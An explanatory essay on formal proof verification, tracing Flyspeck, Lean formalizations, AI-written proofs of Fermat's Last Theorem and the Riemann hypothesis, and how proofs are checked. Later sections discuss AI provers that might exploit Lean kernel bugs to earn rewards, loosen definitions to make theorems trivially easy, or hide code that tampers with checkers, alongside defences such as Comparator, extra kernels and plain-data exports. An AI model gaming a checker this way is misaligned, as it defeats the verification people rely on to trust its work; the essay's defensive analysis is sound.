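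The Flyspeck team announced on August 10, 2014, that they had finished the formal proof. The work had taken about 20 work-years, as Hales had estimated at the start. Mark Adams, one of the project's managers, exported the main part of the proof from HOL Light and confirmed it with a separate system called HOL Zero. At least three groups ran the whole verification, including an anonymous referee for *Forum of Mathematics, Pi*, which published the paper in 2017. So this time a referee could rerun the check instead of trying to read everything.

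The team classified the networks in Isabelle and did everything else in HOL Light, which accepts the Isabelle result as an assumption. The proof therefore still depends on someone having translated that result correctly by hand from one system to the other, a step Hales calls "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project." This weakness is small compared with the doubts in 2003, because a person can compare the two versions of one statement, whereas twelve referees could not finish checking the original code. The remaining doubts about the theorem concern this translation, the formal statement and the proof assistants.

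### Proofs that nobody doubted

Gonthier's team had finished another large formal proof, of the odd-order theorem, in 2012 using Coq. The theorem is about finite groups, which are collections of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. It says that any group with an odd number of operations breaks down into pieces in which the order of the operations does not matter. Walter Feit and John Thompson had proved this in a 255-page paper in 1963. Hales and colleagues describe the formal version as similar to Flyspeck in size and complexity.

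Mathematicians had used the odd-order theorem for decades, so the formal proof by Gonthier's team was valuable more for its library than for confirming the theorem. Flyspeck's contributors had mostly proved their lemmas in the narrowest form the proof needed. Looking back, Hales wanted someone to reorganize those lemmas for other uses, as Gonthier's team had done with theirs.

Hales also helped bring formal proof to mathematicians who had no computer calculations to check. In Quanta Magazine's *The Joy of Why* (2022), Buzzard recalls a talk in Cambridge where Hales proposed a database of precisely stated theorems. When someone asked which software he would use, Hales said Lean, which Buzzard had never heard of.

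### Scholze asks for help

In December 2020 Peter Scholze, who had won a Fields Medal two years earlier, asked Lean users to check one of his theorems. He and Dustin Clausen wanted to replace topological spaces, the standard setting for the study of shapes and continuity, with condensed sets. The theorem was meant to show that a large part of analysis would still work after the change. In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze wrote that the result was so important that "being 99.9% sure is not enough."

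Scholze expected other mathematicians to use the theorem without going through its proof, so a mistake could go unnoticed. Study groups around the world were learning the new theory, but as far as he knew, all of them had stopped before this proof. He also had reason to worry that he could convince people of a wrong proof. He had twice received full marks for wrong solutions in selection exams for the mathematics olympiad, and some top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his that turned out to have a fatal mistake.

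Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math* (2021) describes how Scholze found the argument in a week in July 2019, working almost entirely in his head. Although he was hungover on the Friday, he finished it that day because he was afraid he could not reconstruct it after the weekend. Johan Commelin, who led the formalization, worried that people would not care about a computer check of something Scholze had already proved, so he asked Scholze to say publicly why it mattered.

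Commelin split the proof into pieces and posted them on a discussion board, where volunteers picked the ones that suited their expertise. Scholze answered their questions. By the end of May 2021 they had confirmed the part he was least sure of, and they finished verifying the whole theorem on July 14, 2022. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (2023) quotes Scholze as saying that his main difficulty had been keeping all the objects in his "RAM," and that readers of the proof probably had the same problem. Lean helped him follow the argument as well as check it.

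Referees had given up on checking the Kepler proof, but Scholze asked for a formal check of his own proof before anyone had found a problem with it. Unlike the Kepler proof, his had no large calculations, but it was hard for one person to hold in mind, as is a lot of modern mathematics.

### Formal proof on a new result

In 2014, soon after the proof, Terry Tao predicted that hundreds of mathematicians might one day collaborate and have computers check their papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). His fellow panelists had just discussed whether we live in a simulation, but Tao's predictions drew the most incredulity.

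In November 2023 Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, and Tao organized volunteers to formalize the proof in Lean. The theorem concerns sets of strings of zeros and ones, which are added place by place with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. If adding the strings of a set in pairs gives a set at most K times as large, then at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some set H can cover the original set, where H is no larger than the original and contains the sum of any two of its members.

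The mathematician Liao then lowered the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing one constant in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8. For K = 2, this halves the number of copies, from 8,192 to 4,096. With an ordinary paper, someone would have to reread the argument to check whether the change broke anything. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, explains that with a formal proof one can change the number and see which steps the proof assistant rejects. This seems to have made Liao's improvement fairly easy to formalize.

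Formalizing was still too much work for most mathematicians. *Semialgebraic groups and generalized affine buildings* (2024), a thesis that was partly formalized in Lean as an experiment, advised against formalizing most new results because it took so much time.

### When AI began to write the formal proofs

That advice was out of date within two years. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 early-career researchers to New York for a workshop on Lean. Volunteers had been using spare hours at weekends to work on a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. Workshop participants spent five eight-hour days on the remaining pieces, and Kontorovich added the last step.

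Three months later Math, Inc. used AI to formalize the prime number theorem, with people helping when the AI got stuck. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, lists this as an early milestone in autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into formal proofs by AI. In January 2026 Josef Urban, who had rechecked Flyspeck, reported 130,000 lines formalizing large parts of a topology textbook, produced in two weeks. In March Math, Inc. announced a formal proof about packing balls in 24 dimensions. It had about 500,000 lines, as many as Flyspeck, and was later cut to about 200,000. A group at Meta formalized much of 26 textbooks in May, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September.

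Flyspeck produced 500,000 lines in 20 work-years, or about 100 per working day, while Urban's project averaged more than 9,000 a day. The pruning in March shows that line counts are a poor measure of mathematics, but a difference that large changes which proofs are worth formalizing. The AI systems also had more to build on. By October 2026, Lean's library, mathlib, contained nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors.

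For some mathematicians, formalizing is now part of writing a paper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) recounts how a coauthor told Taylor in February 2026 that AI could probably formalize their papers. Within a month they had two in Lean, though the code was very poor. By November the code was much better, and more than a dozen people in Taylor's research community had verified their own papers. These mathematicians are early adopters with access to the best AI models, so they may not be typical.

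Taylor also uses Lean during the research itself. A paper of more than 100 pages on differential equations may have five or six largely separate parts that have to fit together at the end. Once Lean has confirmed one part, Taylor can treat it as a checkpoint and take more risks with the next. AI writes most of the code, but someone still has to check that the code's definitions and theorems are the intended ones. Taylor, who claims to have been probably the worst student in the class, learned enough Lean to do this in about ten hours of lessons.

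## What can still be wrong after a proof checker says yes?

People who receive Lean code from a stranger, or from a company, have more to check than mathematicians like Taylor who formalize their own papers. In November 2026 Buzzard wrote a guide for them on his blog, Xena. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), he lists four questions to ask before believing that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

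1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof rely on a bug in the checker?

Buzzard was responding partly to the 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6. The papers cover 372 of the about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs. Buzzard blames a sign error for three retractions and points out that none of those papers came with Lean code.

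Buzzard had no reason to expect any of the papers with Lean code to fail his tests, but for many of them nobody had yet done all the tests. He disagrees both with the conclusion that these papers must be right and with the argument that Lean code means little because AI systems cheat and Lean has had bugs.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Buzzard's example of a bad formal version reads, in ordinary notation:

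for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as meaningful and it looks right at first glance. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so if a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides equal 0.

A slip that makes a theorem's Lean statement impossible to prove would soon come to light, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A slip that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of the easier statement. For example, if someone wrote the twin prime conjecture without the condition that p + 2 is also prime, Lean would accept a proof that there are infinitely many primes.

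Anyone who knows Lean and some mathematics can spot such mistakes in a two-line statement. But other statements depend on long chains of definitions that mathlib does not yet contain. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines of code, not including a proof.

The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The complete list consists of some infinite families and 26 exceptions called the sporadic groups. The file that states the theorem draws on over 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct.

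A completed proof is some evidence that the definitions are right. If the code described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. But a definition that is too loose could let extra groups onto the list, which would only make it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on it. So somebody still needs to read the 5,600 lines.

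In OpenAI's release, the problem was often simpler. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some formalizations were finished. The other 250 or so files could also misstate their theorems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

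In December OpenAI released six papers about spaces that have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. A smooth structure determines which curves and functions on a space count as smooth. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof that one exists. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the papers also claim there are infinitely many. The Lean proof therefore settles the conjecture but not this larger claim.

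### Does the code compile?

Compiling is routine for small projects, but Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at it, he put the code in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled.

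Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote the proof. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so agents can decide what to prove next. It also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem, so agents can find and reuse it.

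Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project whose final proof uses 29,511 theorems. People occasionally set priorities but wrote none of the mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Before agents started work on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false statements early.

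Nobody has to read all 13 million lines to trust the result. The proof goes through advanced subjects such as modular forms, and Claude may have defined some of the objects incorrectly, in which case some lemmas would be about the wrong objects. But if valid steps still lead from them to the one-line goal, the goal is true. Those definitions can't change its meaning, because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. The classification of finite simple groups lacks this protection because its statement includes the sporadic groups, which could also be defined incorrectly.

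Some projects are already too large for the current way of rechecking proofs with outside kernels, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. He mentions one with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion. This could weaken one of the main reasons to trust Lean, which is that doubters can rerun the check themselves. If the check needs a machine that few people can afford, most doubters will have to rely on someone else's result.

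### Does the code prove that statement?

Code can compile without proving the theorem. Lean lets people mark an unfinished proof with the word "sorry" and carry on. It also lets them add axioms, which it accepts without proof. Jason Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, thought an extra axiom could reasonably stand in for, say, an important earlier result that is too hard to formalize, but that each one makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He also warned about contradictory assumptions placed before a theorem, since anything follows from a contradiction.

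*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows how an extra axiom can hide a false proof. Ilunga's team at the security company Trail of Bits found a fault in how Lean extracts pieces of text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely distant position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. The team used these two results to prove in Lean that an empty text equals a non-empty one, then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction in a few lines. Lean's editor marked the proof as correct.

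The trick relied on a feature that makes Lean accept the result of a compiled program, not on a fault in the kernel. Lean records this as an additional axiom, so anyone who lists the axioms behind the "proof" sees the three standard ones and a fourth that should not be there. Anthropic's proof uses only the standard three.

A tool called Comparator automates this test. Someone the reader trusts writes a file that states the theorem without its proof, and the prover supplies a second file with the proof. A typical setup in the Lean documentation names the theorem and the permitted axioms, and can also use an independent kernel. Comparator confirms that both files state the same theorem and that the proof uses only the permitted axioms. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic compared its statement of the theorem with the one already in mathlib, which people had written and checked before Claude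 started.

### When the paper and the code contain different proofs

If a proof passes these tests, the theorem is true unless the checker has a bug. The written proof that comes with it may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a small example. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the theorem that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

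along with a bad proof, which factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, but the left side is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct proof. Lean accepted it, although the argument they had supplied was wrong.

The proof that Lean accepts can differ from the original argument, because the AI system keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it, and nobody compares the result with the original. If the original argument is wrong, the system can only succeed by finding a different proof.

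Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof too. One lemma takes an equation with a given function F and limits how sharply its solution can vary. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written version uses m + 4 derivatives of F and the Lean version uses m + 5, so the Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more about F. Both arguments break F into waves and add up the contributions of all the frequencies k. Each extra derivative of F improves the bound by roughly one power of |k|, but solving the equation loses one, so the written proof adds up terms of size 1/|k|³ and the Lean proof adds up terms of size 1/|k|⁴. In two dimensions any power above 2 gives a finite total, so both arguments can work.

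In a second case, the Lean proof uses a different method from the written proof and reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean bound involves an extra quantity but holds at every moment, while the written bound holds at almost every moment, so neither is simply a better version of the other.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof contains an error. They argue that Lean has not checked the written proof, so it needs the same peer review as any other paper. A mathematician who used the lemma with m + 4 derivatives elsewhere would be relying on something that this Lean theorem does not establish. OpenAI describes its files as formalizations of the papers' "results," which readers could easily take to mean that Lean had checked the papers.

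They also argue that no general method can guarantee a faithful translation. No program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop, and they show that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is even harder. This result concerns the worst cases and has little bearing on ordinary papers, whose ambiguities mathematicians resolve all the time. AI can help too. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to a passage that worried them, it reported the discrepancy in about three minutes, though they took much longer to confirm it by hand.

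### Does the proof rely on a bug in the checker?

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found an exception.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. The disproof was false, but it contained no "sorry," and Lean's official kernel accepted it, as did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

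*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the two kernels had unrelated faults. The official kernel failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but skipped a different check, and the false proof had the form needed to get past both. Nanoda had been fixed a week before the Lean bug became public, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

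Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he did not know of a single case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness bug that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared keeping full proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare does not work either.

Paulson thinks Lean's kernel does too much. It has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition, and he had heard that the bug was in one of these rules. In HOL Light and Isabelle, people derive such definitions from a few basic axioms. This takes a lot of work, but a mistake in it cannot make the kernel accept a contradiction. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, so a smaller kernel reduces the risk but does not remove it.

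His doubts about second checkers now look too strong. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped the Lean team search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and they found several more programming mistakes. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of them. The mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from proofs anyone was relying on, but they show that the two kernels often fail in different places.

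### A proof about the checker

More kernels followed, and the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing them, now has 36 (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, thought the real solution was a checker proven never to accept a false statement. He first tried to build one that would justify each of its own steps in a simpler logic, but it was too slow to be practical.

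The checker that worked is con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and the proof about it under Breitner's close supervision, and in October 2026 it became one of four additional kernels that come with Lean. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they have a model in set theory, meaning a way to interpret all of them as true statements about sets. A contradiction cannot be true, so con-leche should never accept one. De Moura reports that it checks all of mathlib in about 100 seconds using eight threads.

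That guarantee rests on several assumptions. One is that the set theory behind the model is free of contradictions. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Lean's logic is about as strong as the usual axioms of set theory plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinities so large that the usual axioms cannot prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) proved that Lean and this extended set theory have exactly the same theorems about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Most mathematicians would probably worry much less about a contradiction in this set theory than about a programming mistake.

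The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have let a bad proof through. People also have to read the formal statement of what con-leche guarantees, as they do for any other theorem.

The remaining assumption is that the software that runs con-leche works correctly. A correct program can still give wrong answers if the compiler mistranslates it or if the runtime, the supporting code it uses while running, has a fault. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes how feeding large numbers of test inputs to a formally verified compression program exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime.

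Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler or runtime fault would have to affect both languages in the same way to make both kernels accept an invalid proof. But con-ron depends on the tool that connects Rust code to Lean proofs, and both kernels depend on the hardware.

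### When the prover looks for faults

For most of Lean's history, its users were trying to write valid proofs. An honest mistake gets past the kernel only if it falls where a check is missing, which is very unlikely. The bugs de Moura described in August were especially hard to hit by accident, because exploiting them meant using special code to send a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally checks it first. A long record with few known soundness bugs was good evidence for users like these.

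It is much weaker evidence about a prover that searches for faults, because such a prover needs only one bug, however rarely ordinary proofs would trigger it. This also changes the case for a second kernel. When mistakes are honest, we can ask how often two kernels fail on the same proof, but a determined prover can study both and build a proof that both will accept, as the Collatz example shows. Extra kernels still help, because the same proof has to get past all of them.

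AI also makes kernel bugs easier to find. Patrick Hulin had found another one earlier in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). The bug could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if hostile code ran in the same process. Comparator was not vulnerable. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* now gives different advice for honest proof attempts and those that may be meant to mislead.

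An AI system might look for such bugs without anyone asking it to. If a company trains a model by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepts, a proof that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one. In December, Breitner wrote that he had not yet seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to. That is reassuring about the models people have watched so far, but a successful exploit might go unnoticed.

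Two specialists have bet $256 on the question in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026). Max, who works on security and formal methods, expects that within a year a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator and get at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean programmers before they find the flaw. Thomas, who reviews code for mathlib, is betting against it.

Max argues that training of this kind regularly produces models that cheat, and those models are quickly becoming more capable. Thomas also expects models to cheat and more bugs to turn up, but he thinks experts would catch them. Comparator extracts the proof as plain data, which cannot run hidden code, and experts can then examine that data in many ways. For example, when they write the faulty definition from the Collatz proof back out as ordinary Lean code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches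 the kernel.

Thomas's argument seems convincing for famous problems, where a surprising proof attracts experts immediately. It is less convincing for hundreds of minor results released on one day, since most will never get 48 hours of anyone's attention. Those results need automatic checks, and running con-leche and con-ron on every proof would block most of the known ways to exploit a kernel.

Tampering with the statement would then be a better way to cheat. Thomas admits that he says little about this risk in his analysis. If one AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof, it can make the theorem easier by loosening a definition somewhere in thousands of lines, and every kernel will correctly accept the result. Comparator only prevents this if someone other than the prover has written or carefully read the statement. That was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement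 takes one line, but nobody is known to have done it for the 5,600 lines behind the classification of finite simple groups.

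## How was the machine-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis accepted within a day?

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code, longer than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and it came with no readable version. The next day the people who develop Lean and mathlib certified that it was correct.

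Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler had found that multiplying 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) over all primes p gives the same total, so the function carries information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that at every other zero, the real part is ½.

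If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes below any large number must be close to a standard estimate. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below one trillion, and the estimate is too high by 38,263. The hypothesis limits the error at that point to about 1.1 million, and it gives a similar limit for every larger number, including those too large for computers to check.

### A four-page note

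Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note, with the code in a 14-part archive, according to IANS (2026). Torres reports that Alpöge said written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

The note sketches the idea without proving anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of it. The proof is based on an argument that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. The argument limits the number of solutions, N, by building a polynomial that is zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so N is at most d. If each solution is a zero repeated m times, then N is at most d/m, which is a much better limit.

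Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but a whole number can't be differentiated. Claude instead used a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. To estimate a weighted count of the prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain √X steps long. Alpöge had steered the work toward the right setting, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline starts on October 6 and reaches the generalized hypothesis on November 16. That version covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, the primes ending in 7.

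Mathematicians had good reason to doubt the announcement. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035.

### What Sutherland checked on the first day

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the code that same day, and Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled it after him. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, published a running table of results. By 22:05 UTC most of the checks had finished. The main ones were these:

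| Check | Result on November 20 (UTC) | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules (files of Lean code) | Passed at 16:43 | Broken or missing code |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Passed: only the three standard ones | Unfinished proofs and extra assumptions |
| Compare the mathlib files with the official copies | Passed: identical, byte for byte | Altered definitions in the library |
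| Send every module through Lean's kernel again | Passed at about 18:17 | Theorems that reached the library without a kernel check |
| Run nanoda on the whole proof | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads | A bug that only the official kernel has |
| Run con-leche on the whole proof | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes on 64 threads | Most programming mistakes in the other kernels |
| Compare the theorems with a separate file of statements, using con-leche | Passed at 21:19 | A valid proof of some other theorem |
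| Run lean4lean, another separately written kernel, on every module | Passed at about 21:55 | A bug that the other kernels share but lean4lean does not |
| Run Comparator from start to finish | Still running | Same as the statement and kernel checks, with a second tool |

Compiling was the weakest of these tests, because code with "sorry" in place of a proof still compiles. The list of axioms reveals these omissions, since Lean records every unfinished proof as an additional axiom.

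Some programs could not check the whole proof at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one kind of definition that it uses. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. In five modules, lean4lean reached its default step limit, but it passed them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Claude was involved in the checking too. Sutherland ran the tests with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Claude had written con-leche. Correlated errors would have been a reasonable worry if all the evidence had come from one company's model, but other programmers had written nanoda and lean4lean. Sutherland also published the commands, so anyone could repeat the tests without an AI system.

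### Why the statement needed its own file

The main theorem in Alpöge's code has mathlib's name for the Riemann hypothesis, but a symbol redefined a million lines earlier could have made the theorem trivial.

The Lean community wrote a short file that states the theorem and imports only mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's 17 million lines could affect what the file means. Comparator and con-leche then each confirmed that the theorem he had proved was the one in the file.

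That left mathlib's own definition for people to judge. In ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½

The definition uses n + 1 because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. It mentions s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere. A mathematician can compare the definition with a textbook's in a few minutes.

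The definition of the zeta function itself takes more work to check. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, described how they built the theory of these functions in mathlib and stated the Riemann hypothesis. They also used the theory to prove a theorem of Dirichlet's, which implies, for instance, that infinitely many primes end in 7. A badly wrong definition would probably have blocked that proof, so people had some evidence that the definitions were correct more than a year before anyone needed them to check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

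### Why the checkers read an export

Lean code can contain programs that run while it is being compiled. The proof had 17 million lines written by an AI system, so nobody could rule out a hidden program that tampered with the checker or changed what appeared on the screen.

Sutherland therefore converted the compiled proof into an export, a plain list of definitions, theorems and proofs. It takes up about 62 gigabytes, or 7.7 when compressed. A checker reads the export as data and never runs any of it. Even if hidden code interfered with the conversion, the file would still have to contain a valid proof of the right statement to pass the check. The export is like the certificates for the Pythagorean triples in this respect.

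The export also made the check much easier to repeat, because someone who downloads it does not have to compile anything. With con-leche, the check took Sutherland less than four minutes. It needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than a typical laptop has, but a doubter could rent a suitable machine for an hour.

### The certification

At 13:55 UTC on November 21, about 21 hours after Sutherland had finished compiling, the Lean and Mathlib developers published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They declared "full confidence" in the proof and went through Buzzard's four questions one at a time. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. The official kernel, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted the export.

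The statement certifies the Riemann hypothesis but does not cover the other four theorems in Alpöge's main file. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo covered those in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which links to an explanation of why each of the five formal statements means what it should. On November 21 he also finished his own run of the compiler, the axiom list, Lean's kernel and nanoda, with no errors.

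Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of an error was about zero, according to APPSO's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand because he considered a Lean certificate the strongest check there is.

Acceptance was less complete outside the field. Singal (2026) writes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* about a supposed debunking of the proof and the many people who amplified it. Most of the public cannot run Lean or judge what a kernel does, so, like Goldman's novice, they have to decide which experts to believe.

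### Masullo's 940 pages

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another claimed proof of the generalized hypothesis. EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026) appeared at 19:57 UTC, less than an hour after nanoda had accepted the Lean proof. Alessandro Masullo had worked on the 940-page draft for 12 years without AI, and Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had been reading it and giving feedback for months. They had planned to spend another year on it before making it public.

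Unlike the Lean code, Masullo's draft has a plan that people can follow, which APPSO outlines. A formula of André Weil's relates a sum over primes to a sum over the zeros of the zeta function. In 1998 Alain Connes turned it into a trace formula, but only for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo tried to extend Connes's formula to all primes. He then used a deliberately coarse way of measuring functions, in which only zeros inside a narrow strip around the line with real part ½ can contribute. Shrinking the strip toward the line would rule out zeros anywhere else.

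According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil reported that several readers had told him about problems they had found in it with the help of AI models. Vakil said Masullo would have to resolve the problems before anyone could accept the proof.

Masullo and Conrad already knew of scattered gaps, according to 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026), but it is unclear whether readers found the same ones. The reports also don't show that the approach is hopeless. Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had a serious gap too, which took about a year to repair.

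By the evening of November 20, a number theorist could have said roughly how Masullo's argument was supposed to work but not whether it did, and could have said that Alpöge's proof was correct but not how it worked. Lean automatically rejects a proof with a gap, whereas someone has to notice a gap in Masullo's 940 pages of prose. AI models made finding such gaps much faster, but a reader still cannot be sure the proof is correct when they find none.

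### Three proofs and their delays

*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) notes that mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof. Earlier computer proofs took much longer. Appel and Haken finished their proof of the four color theorem in June 1976 and published it in December 1977, but some graph theorists withheld acceptance until a new proof appeared in 1997, and Gonthier's formal proof came 29 years after the original. Hales and Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, but it was not published in full until eight years later, or formally checked until sixteen years later.

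However, these delays are measured from different points. Gonthier and the Flyspeck team started formalizing long after the original proofs were public, and took years to finish. Alpöge and Claude completed their whole project in about six weeks, before they announced anything, so the one-day delay includes only the time other people needed to satisfy themselves.

The proof could be accepted within a day only because others had already put the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in mathlib, and specialists had checked and accepted it. Alpöge's code depended directly on no library except mathlib, so nobody had to judge unfamiliar definitions to understand the theorem. Without a shared statement, people might have spent weeks reading definitions, as they would have to for the classification of finite simple groups.

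The checkers were more recent. In late July, anyone who doubted an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis could have pointed to the false Collatz proof. By mid-October, Lean came with more kernels, and de Moura had announced a single command to run them all. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of giving a wrong answer without warning. Breitner had only just created con-leche when the community used it.

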